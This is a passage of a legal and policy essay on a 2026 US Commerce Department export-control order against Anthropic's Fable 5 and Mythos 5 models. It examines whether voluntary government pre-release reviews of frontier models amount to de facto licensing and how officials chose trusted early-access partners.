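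In an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated activity. The requirement applies immediately, with no public rulemaking. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The chipmaker Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The letters often come before a broader public rule. BIS had normally used them for a known type of product going to a named buyer, but the June directive covered every foreigner in the world. It was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

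Just Security, writing before the letter became public, guessed that Lutnick had relied on the weapons power. He had instead cited a related power over activities connected with foreign military intelligence services, together with a separate provision on emerging technology. The 2018 Act tells the president to control Americans' activities connected with those services, as well as with missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

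Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Commerce Secretary impose "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That plainly describes an is-informed letter, which helps the government's case a good deal. But the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies identify such technologies through a process that must include a period for public comment.

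Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days, so nobody had consulted the public about them in particular. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-offs from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This does not settle whether anyone had identified the technology. The government could argue that some earlier, wider category of AI technology already covered the models, or that an interim control exists to fill the gap until the process is finished. The second argument fits the word "interim" but is hard to reconcile with "identified pursuant to".

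The Secretary also may not use section 4817 to control material that Congress has exempted from economic sanctions, including "informational materials" such as publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this exemption as a feature of sanctions law that the export regulations lack, but section 4817 refers to it directly. It is an open question whether the exemption covers a model or its answers.

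**The military-intelligence rule** does not depend on the identification process. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few heavily sanctioned states. BIS reviews applications with a "presumption of denial", so an application from Anthropic would probably have failed. Lutnick granted no licences under the rule and instead removed the requirement, first for some users and then for all.

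The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the finding of risk has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of country or use, unprecedented. The government's best answer is probably that a ban on China alone would have stopped nobody, because a Chinese intelligence officer would not open an account under his own name and Anthropic could not tell a real Canadian from someone posing as one. But the same could be true of almost any online service, and if that is enough to justify a worldwide requirement, the list of countries in the rule has very little effect.

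### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both provisions apply only if something leaves the country or if a foreigner inside the country receives something that the law treats as exported. When a programmer in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5, the model runs on a server and sends back text. The programmer never receives the weights or source code.

The usual view has been that this is a service, not an export. BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the first, as DeButts (2014) summarised it, BIS decided that a company renting out computing capacity is outside the regulations as long as it does not export controlled software or technology. The 2014 opinion covered applications that customers use in the cloud without downloading (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that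 BIS still had all three on its website.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. In 2016, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The Harvard Law Review essay adds a comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving object code to a foreigner is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes, with difficulty, recover the source code from it.

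The House has also acted as if BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. On 12 January 2026, it voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power (CM Trade Law, 2026). The bill's sponsor said that, under the current rules, "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The bill was still pending in June. The vote is decent evidence that legislators believed the power was missing, though they sometimes pass a bill only to remove a doubt.

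The other reading focuses on what a user can get out of a model. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that if a model gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could itself be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received it. The government can also argue that if a foreign laboratory can copy enough of a model's abilities through distillation, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the model itself.

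*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the export control system assumes a controlled item moves from one country to another, whereas a hosted model can give people abroad access to a capability without the model itself moving. A law that covers only the movement of items will miss much of the danger.

The usual view seems to describe the law in June 2026 better. Lutnick's letter controlled the models and did not identify particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help to build. The theory about outputs would have fitted a ban only on answers containing working attack code, but it does not fit a ban on a Canadian using Fable 5 to draft a contract. The distillation argument is more a reason to change the law than an account of what the law covers.

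The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since the weights are the technology. But barring them may have been the least sensible part of the order. Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 in his second letter, four days before he lifted the remaining restrictions.

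If access is an export, an American company whose sales software passes requests to a frontier model in the background has to know the nationality of everyone on its staff. Mayer Brown suggests that a broad reading could cover any AI product sold over the cloud, but thinks the government may have been concerned only with the offensive abilities of these models.

Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the directive aside, calling the harm to its business "existential". Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the interruption Legion was complaining about. The 2018 Act also limits court review of Commerce's actions under it, so a judge may never fully decide whether the directive was lawful.

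### The directive against Fuller's requirements

An order can be lawful and still be a bad way to govern. The rule of law is the ideal that government acts through general, public, stable rules that bind officials and that courts can enforce. The best-known account of what such rules need is in *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller tells the story of a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight different ways, each of which corresponds to a requirement. Rules should be general, public, prospective (aimed at future conduct), clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey, reasonably stable, and applied by officials as written.

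A single order is not a rule, and every legal system issues many orders to one party, such as an injunction or a recall of one manufacturer's brakes. So it would be unfair to fail the June directive merely for naming Anthropic. The table's assessment covers the order together with the rules that Commerce said it was applying.

| Requirement | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | Lutnick named two models and gave no standard for judging others |
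| Public | Partly | The statute and regulations are public, but the letter was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June |
| Prospective | Yes, in form | The ban covered only later access, though no published rule had warned Anthropic before launch |
| Clear | Partly | Anthropic knew whom to exclude but not what to fix |
| Consistent | Doubtful | BIS had told companies for years that remote access was not an export |
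| Possible to obey | Yes, at a high price | Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too |
| Stable | No | Commerce changed the terms twice in eighteen days and reserved the right to do so again |
| Applied as written | Disputed | Commerce used a rule about military intelligence in listed countries against all foreigners |

Some of these marks matter more than others. It would be unreasonable to hold the instability too strongly against Commerce, since the changes restored people's access. Fuller did not expect any government to meet every requirement perfectly, and he thought the requirements could conflict.

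The lack of a general standard is more serious because it makes several of the other faults worse. With a published test for when a bypass is bad enough to justify a recall, Anthropic could have checked Fable 5 before launch, and everyone else could have checked whether Commerce was applying the test evenly. Without one, critics could suspect that the administration was punishing a company it was already fighting in court. The conflict with BIS's own opinions is also a failing, because a company that had read the official guidance carefully would have concluded that it needed no licence.

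### In defence of the directive

Defenders of the order argue that Congress deliberately gave the executive broad export powers, because foreign threats change faster than legislation and the officials who see the intelligence are in the executive branch. In the policy section of the 2018 Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, Congress wrote that enforcement needs "the ability to swiftly interdict unapproved transfers". It also provided for is-informed letters in the section that Lutnick cited. On this view, the 2018 Act already gives the executive a legal basis for reviewing AI models, though critics say Congress has passed no law for that purpose.

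This is a good reply to anyone who calls the directive lawless, but a weaker defense of how Commerce used the Act. "Unapproved transfers" are those that already need approval, so the phrase concerns enforcing existing controls more than creating new ones. The next paragraph of the policy section calls for "a regular and robust process" to identify critical technologies. Congress seems to have wanted both speed and a process, but in June Commerce acted quickly against Anthropic without such a process.

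Another administration might well have done something similar. Faced with a warning from Amazon that the NSA appeared to confirm, many officials of either party would have used the fastest tool they had. In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of advanced models under export control, in a rule that the Trump administration later announced it would rescind. But that rule did not restrict ordinary use of hosted models, and BIS published it for the whole industry. The objection does not depend on who is president, and if any administration would be tempted to use the power this way, that is a reason to limit it.

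The argument from urgency is the strongest of the three, at least for the first few days. If officials believed that a public model could work as a weapon, they could not have waited months for public comment. They also asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before issuing the order. An emergency order would be fairly easy to defend if the department replaced it with a reasoned one, or dropped it, within a week or so. Urgency was a weaker justification by the end of June, when the order was more than two weeks old and Commerce still had not published its reasons or a standard.

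The existing regulations already allow for a published standard. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could work out which technical features of a model cause concern and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Every developer could then see roughly which models were covered. BIS could not have done this on the Friday afternoon, but it could have started work the following Monday.

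## When a voluntary review works like a licence

Commerce is not publicly known to have issued a second order like the June directive. Since then, officials have instead asked developers for early access, more testing or a smaller launch. Developers have generally agreed, and the White House describes the arrangement as voluntary. Critics think developers agree because of what happened to Anthropic. They call this de facto licensing because, they say, developers need the government's consent to release a model even though no law requires it.

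### The argument and who makes it

In the June executive order, Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, every other developer saw the Commerce Department take a model offline within hours. When an official now asks a developer to wait, the request therefore carries a threat, even if the official never mentions export controls. A company that gives in to a threat has not freely consented, and if no company can safely refuse a review, the review works like a licence.

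Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest version of this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He grants that no single step created a licensing regime but says the steps together amount to one. He calls the use of export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". He also thinks OpenAI had already learned from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over a contract for classified systems, since OpenAI signed its own contract a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

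People on the right make much the same argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published on 26 June, describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) quote both men in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

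Until late June, another possible explanation for the directive was that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic. Then officials asked OpenAI, which had no similar quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The technology journalist Timothy Lee concluded from this that Anthropic was not a special case (Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The request does make a general policy more likely, but officials could have had such a policy and also wanted to punish Anthropic.

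Some of these critics want the government to have a role. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames legislators for failing to act on years of warnings, and complains that the result is "critical business decisions guided entirely by vibes". A licence normally comes with criteria and a decision that the applicant can challenge. According to the Foundation for American Innovation commentary, even the administration does not seem to know what a developer would have to do to satisfy it. If so, the review is in one respect worse than a licence, because it lacks clear criteria.

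### The White House's answer and section 3(c)

In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the full launch of GPT-5.6. A White House official objected to the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official said that the tests and meetings were voluntary and that the June order ruled out licensing.

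About a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Both statements can be right. Fable 5 was under a formal licence requirement at the time and GPT-5.6 never was, so Lutnick had only Fable 5 to approve.

But the White House did not keep the two tracks separate. In a statement on Fable 5's return, quoted in the LessWrong post *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles thanked companies for helping to "implement the President's EO", including through work on model access and safeguard testing. She was crediting the voluntary order while Commerce was lifting a compulsory one. A developer could reasonably conclude that officials saw the two as a single programme.

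Both sides claim more from section 3(c) of the order than it supports. Conner calls the June directive a "stark contradiction" of the clause, but Lutnick relied on export law, which the clause does not touch. The clause also does not rule out all licensing, although the White House official implied that it did. It has even less bearing on whether licensing exists in practice. The critics claim that developers need consent even though no law requires it, so the absence of a legal requirement cannot refute them.

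### What courts count as coercion

American courts have dealt with this kind of problem mainly in free-speech cases, where an official who has no power to ban something pressures a private business to drop it.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable for young people. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone. In its notices, it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually came by later to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor testified that he had pulled the books to avoid going to court. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

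The leading modern case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers in New York. The NRA, the gun-rights group, alleged that she had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at four factors in particular:

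- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No one factor decides the matter. The Court also accepted that an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Officials remain free to argue, criticise and persuade, even forcefully. (Winning this point did the NRA little good. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.)

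*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to get a court to rule on whether officials coerced a company. Two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them, by six votes to three, without deciding whether anyone had been coerced. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The plaintiffs therefore could not show that the officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

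All three cases concern speech, but officials who ask a developer to delay a model because it is good at hacking may not care what anyone says with it. Courts also have not settled how far releasing a model counts as speech. The cases are therefore more useful for recognising pressure from officials than for predicting who would win a lawsuit.

### Two requests under the *Vullo* factors

The administration has made at least two requests that can be tested this way. On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, and Commerce then ordered it to. According to the blog post *The US Government Just Put Claude Fable 5 Down*, The Verge reported that officials gave the company ninety minutes to comply or face export controls. If that is accurate, the case is easy, because the officials named a penalty and set a deadline, and the department that could impose the penalty did so the same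 day.

The GPT-5.6 request is harder to judge. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and that it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Nobody has published the wording. Sam Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026), so the little evidence about the tone favours the government.

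The critics have a stronger argument about authority. Neither White House office can impose an export control, but Altman said that Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Lutnick had signed the directive against Anthropic less than two weeks before the request became public, and Fable 5 was still offline. The Rhode Island commission in *Bantam Books* had no power of its own either, and the Court gave that little weight.

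No one at OpenAI has said publicly that the company felt threatened. This supports the government's case only weakly, because a company negotiating with its regulator has good reason to be polite. No official is known to have mentioned a penalty either, so any threat would have to come entirely from the example of Fable 5.

A judge would probably let a coercion claim go forward if OpenAI swore that it had understood the request as a threat and if the release counted as speech. Without such testimony, the claim looks weak.

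Officials are also allowed to warn people about lawful penalties, as a tax inspector does when he writes "pay or we will take you to court". Vullo was accused of using insurance violations to get something unrelated to insurance. If Commerce honestly believed that a model was about to reach Chinese military intelligence, warning the developer that it might need a licence would be ordinary enforcement, and more considerate than sending the letter unannounced. Using the same power to influence which American companies receive a model first would be much harder to defend.

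### Developers' own reasons to cooperate

The weakest step in the licensing argument is the claim that developers agree to review because they know what happened to Anthropic. They were cooperating before it happened. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that every major American frontier developer was taking part in voluntary evaluations before release by early May. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order* reports that OpenAI publicly promised on 5 June, a week before the directive, to let federal agencies assess its models under the new order. Fear of an export order cannot explain any of this, because nobody had yet used one against a model.

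Developers have clear reasons to cooperate. Government testers may find something the developer missed, and if criminals later misuse the model, the developer can point out that officials examined it. The government is also a large customer. And a company that helps shape the procedure may end up with one that suits it better than it suits smaller rivals. Critics often make this complaint about OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for some AI regulation.

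Axios reported that both companies were pressing the administration in late June to codify a review process. This is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because a developer already subject to an unwritten review would want it written down even if it had never wanted a review.

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5.6 preview has the same ambiguity. The company presented its compliance as voluntary and as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while saying that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Roytburg and Nolan contrast this with Anthropic, which had no choice. But a company that is free to sell to everyone today does not need a path to broader availability. The statement makes most sense if OpenAI expected trouble from going ahead with a full release, perhaps an export order or only bad relations with officials whose help it wanted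 later.

Altman was blunter in a post that Conner quotes, calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying that it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The government's request clearly changed what OpenAI did, so a customer kept out of the preview would start with much better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, who could not prove this kind of causal link. But the change does not show that OpenAI was coerced, because the government may have persuaded it.

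Developers accepted the testing before anyone had threatened them, so on this evidence it can fairly be called voluntary. That description is much less convincing for the limit on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did not want and accepted while a rival's product was still offline.

A voluntary review can also become compulsory in practice without any threat from officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to turn into "de facto standards of care", and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputations. For example, a hospital or bank might refuse to buy a model that had not been reviewed. Developers would then have less choice, but the pressure would come largely from the market and have little to do with export powers.

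### The launches after August

The voluntary framework was ready in early August. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. This affects how voluntary the delay is, because the thirty days need not hold up a developer if officials test an unfinished model, but if they want a nearly finished one, the developer will probably spend much of that period waiting.

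OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first big test of voluntary review. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called this a "productive process". He said the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the government had asked for no changes (Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026)).

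Altman also said that the release had taken longer than he hoped, but the government did not cause all of the delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself slowed the launch to add safety testing, after deciding that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A customer who sued over the wait would therefore struggle to show, as *Murthy* requires, that the government caused it.

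In July, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government about GPT-5.6, without saying what they were. Two months later, there was apparently nothing to fix in Astra. Astra may have been in better shape, or officials may have become less strict. But Altman had also predicted in July that the next review would be smoother because "we understand it and know how to go with it better". Applicants for an ordinary licence also learn what the inspector looks for and make changes before they apply, so the inspector finds little to fix. A review that leads to few changes is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer has no power.

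Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It said it was voluntarily giving the government early access and would collect testers' feedback before a wide release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google explained the limited launch by saying that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". There is no public sign that officials asked for the limited launch, though by then they may not have needed to.

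Less is known about the later Fable models. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised officials early access, and if it has kept that promise, they saw the later models before release too. Anthropic made the promise at the end of the dispute over the June directive, so it is harder to treat as a free choice than the promise OpenAI made on 5 June.

No developer is publicly known to have refused a review or a request for delay since June. Some smaller companies may stay out because they know too little about the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that firms the White House had not briefed might not opt in for this reason. That worry assumes that a company can stay out. A firm well behind the frontier probably can, because the government has little reason to care whether a weaker model goes through review, but this does not help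 a company like OpenAI or Google much.

### Evidence that would separate fear from cooperation

More launches like these will not settle whether developers agree to delays freely or out of fear, because agreement is likely in either case. A refusal would be stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer with nothing to fear agrees to 80% of requests for delay and a frightened one agrees to 98%. Three agreements in a row would be less than twice as likely from the frightened developer, while a single refusal would be ten times as likely from the one with nothing to fear.

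What happens after a refusal is even more informative. The only well-documented case is Anthropic's, and the export order followed within hours. That is alarming, but it is a single case, involving a model that was already public and had a reported bypass. If a developer refused a request to delay an unreleased model and launched it without repercussions, the licensing argument would be much weaker. If Commerce responded with another letter, few people would still call the review voluntary.

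Records could help without anyone having to take that risk. The most useful records would be the messages in which officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's internal discussion of whether to agree. If its executives talked mostly about Fable 5, the critics are right about that launch. If they talked about security flaws that the government's testers had found, the White House's account looks much more credible. Congress could ask for these records, and a court might order the parties to produce them.

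Officials could also provide some evidence themselves. They could state in writing that refusing a review or a delay will not by itself lead to an export control, and that Commerce will impose one only on stated grounds that would apply to any developer. This statement would not bind a determined administration, but it would give a company considering refusal something to show a judge.

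## Choosing which customers get a new model first

A limited launch affects many companies that take no part in the talks between a developer and the government. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, about 20 companies got the model first. The rest had to wait without having agreed to the arrangement, even if OpenAI agreed to it freely.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. It knew it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

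The request came from two White House offices, according to one anonymous source, who told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. On Wednesday 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview the same day. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported. He hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later".

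The preview opened on Friday 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced it in milder language than Altman had used with his staff, describing a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI could have shared that list without asking anyone to approve it. Altman's memo is probably the better evidence, since he was telling his own staff what to expect, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies. But the public does not know which official approved them, or whether anyone removed a name from OpenAI's list.

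OpenAI did not name the partners in its announcement. The partners could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and through its API, which connects other companies' software to its models, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them. Among those people it listed "cyber defenders", whom the limit was supposed to help.

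The preview covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the cheapest, Luna. This is harder to justify than limiting only Sol. OpenAI wrote that Terra performed about as well as its existing GPT-5.5. If "Mythos-like" ability was the reason for the limit, it justified holding back Sol but only weakly justified holding back Terra. However, officials may have disagreed with OpenAI's description of Terra, and OpenAI itself reported strong improvements in hacking ability across all three models.

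Axios reported in its 8 July story on the clearance that CAISI had done the additional testing and that OpenAI's technical experts had stayed in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI had announced that all three models would launch that Thursday. It was also "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The general public got the models on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. The preview had lasted thirteen days.

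### Gold Eagle and the developers' partner lists

In mid-July, the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle. Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that uses AI to pool reports of software flaws in critical infrastructure, rank them and coordinate repairs. It appears to be the clearinghouse Trump called for in the June order.

CNBC then reported that Gold Eagle would also control who gets new models. Anthropic would need the government's approval for its partners in Glasswing, and OpenAI for its partners in Daybreak, a similar programme for its own cybersecurity model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* treats this as a lasting transfer of power from the developers to the government.

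The evidence is thinner than that. According to The Next Web, CNBC had two anonymous sources for the claim that the administration was taking over these decisions, but apparently only one for the claim that Gold Eagle would make them. Quartz also attributes the Gold Eagle claim to one person, though its article wrongly describes Fable 5 as still under restriction, weeks after the restriction had ended. A White House official denied the story, repeating that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. "Scope" presumably includes who gets the model, so the denial and the report cannot both be right.

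The claim has some logic, since an office that ranks the most dangerous flaws would have a good idea of which defenders most need a new model. But Trump's order deals with the clearinghouse and the trusted partners in separate sections, and nothing in it gives the clearinghouse a say over partners. After officials briefed companies on the voluntary framework in August, it was still unclear which partners would get early access, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". So companies believed that somebody was choosing partners, but Gold Eagle's role remains unconfirmed.

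Lutnick's list of more than 100 organisations that could use Mythos 5 again is better documented, because he attached it to an official letter. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). That explains why he thought access could be restored at all, but not why he picked these organisations. He sent the letter on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its preview, so the government was helping to decide who could use the newest models of two leading developers at the same time.

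### Selection without stated criteria

The June order does not define a trusted partner, so a company that is left out cannot tell whether officials thought it less useful than others, considered it a security risk or had never heard of it. It also cannot show that it resembles a company that was chosen.

Within a day of the order, the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that there were no criteria for choosing the first customers and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. That is sensible advice for a company with lawyers in Washington, but a county hospital is unlikely to have any and may never learn that there is a list.

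In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares the arrangement with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. He dislikes the idea of an "FDA for AI", but argues that an established approval process at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals. He is concerned mainly with developers, but customers are in a worse position, because a customer who was never considered has nobody to negotiate with, while Anthropic and OpenAI could send staff to Washington to ask what officials wanted.

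None of this proves that officials treated anyone unfairly. There were only 20 places, and officials may have had a sound reason for each. Even with published criteria, some deserving companies would have missed out, but they could have checked whether they met the criteria, and a congressional committee could have checked whether officials had applied them.

### The value of a thirteen-day lead

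In a hypothetical case with invented figures, two rival security firms search their clients' software for flaws. The government approves Firm A for the GPT-5.6 preview, and Firm B has to wait. Each firm finds 10 serious flaws a day with older models and 15 with the new one.

Between 26 June and 9 July, A finds 195 flaws and B finds 130. After that they work at the same speed, so B never falls more than 65 flaws behind. That is only a little over 1% of what either firm would find in a year with the new model.

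Contracts are a bigger problem for B. Suppose the two firms compete for 12 contracts a year, worth $6 million each, and each firm normally wins half. While only A has the new model, A's chance of winning a contract rises to 70%, so B loses an average of $1.2 million on each contract awarded during that time. Clients award an average of 0.43 contracts in thirteen days, so B can expect to lose about $500,000.

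| Length of A's lead | Extra flaws A finds | Contracts awarded in that time | Revenue B can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as in the GPT-5.6 preview | 65 | 0.4 | $0.5 million |
| 63 days, as between the start of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5 | 315 | 2.1 | $2.5 million |
| A full year | 1,825 | 12 | $14.4 million |

A firm's actual loss could differ greatly from the averages, depending on luck. Many firms in B's position would lose nothing because no client happened to be choosing a supplier in those two weeks, but one could lose a contract worth millions.

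B can also be at a disadvantage after the preview ends, because security firms usually build their own software around a model. If that takes 30 days, A's new product is ready on 26 July and B's on 8 August. Clients may also treat a place on the list as a government endorsement. RUSI thinks trusted-partner status may have commercial value in itself.

Some real companies waited less than thirteen days, because OpenAI planned to admit more customers in the second week and widened the preview on 7 July. But on 26 June outsiders could not have known how long the wait would be, since OpenAI had promised general availability only "in the coming weeks". A firm in B's position would not have known whether to ask a client to wait.

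On these numbers, the GPT-5.6 preview alone did modest commercial harm. The harm would be much greater if the same companies got early access every time. Five such previews a year would give A a total lead of 65 days, about the same as in the second row of the table. A longer preview, which the order allows, would have a similar effect. Just Security raises the possibility that a developer and the government would keep a model among themselves and a few partners and never release it broadly.

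### Room for political favour

In August, three months before the midterms, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress warned that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee. One party would then have a better model than the other during the campaign, and the public might never find out.

Officials could have a legitimate reason to admit a party committee, so the example is harder to dismiss than it may seem. Russian military intelligence broke into the Democratic committee's computers in 2016, so both parties have good reason to look for flaws in their systems. Admitting the Republicans would look suspicious only to someone who knew that the Democrats had been left off the list despite applying or having an equal need. The advantage would extend beyond security. OpenAI's announcement did not say that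 partners could use GPT-5.6 only for defence, and a campaign could also use such a model to write advertisements or analyse voter data.

Conner presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either committee was on a list or that politics influenced any selection. Such an obvious case would also be hard to hide, because the developer would know, some of its employees would probably object, and it would have to keep doing business with both parties after the election. Londoño calls the executive's power over AI companies "ripe for abuse or subjective cronyism". Very few people would notice less blatant favouritism, such as giving a place to a donor's security firm but not to its equally good rival, and those who did would struggle to prove the reason for it.

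The Just Security essay treats the order as part of what it calls the "Chokepoint State", a way of governing in which officials control access to something everyone needs and use it to reward allies and punish enemies. It takes the law firm's advice to approach agencies early as a sign of patronage. That seems a little unfair to the lawyers, who would give similar advice about any scarce permit. But without published criteria to work toward, a company can do little to improve its chances except get on good terms with the officials who choose.

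### Foreign customers and allied governments

Foreign companies and governments do not know whether they can become trusted partners. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Axios reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

The EU had been seeking access to Mythos for some time. At the start of July, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partner countries to be part of the process so that everyone would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

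Exclusion was partial. After Commerce lifted the export controls, Anthropic continued with its stated plan to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. But Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

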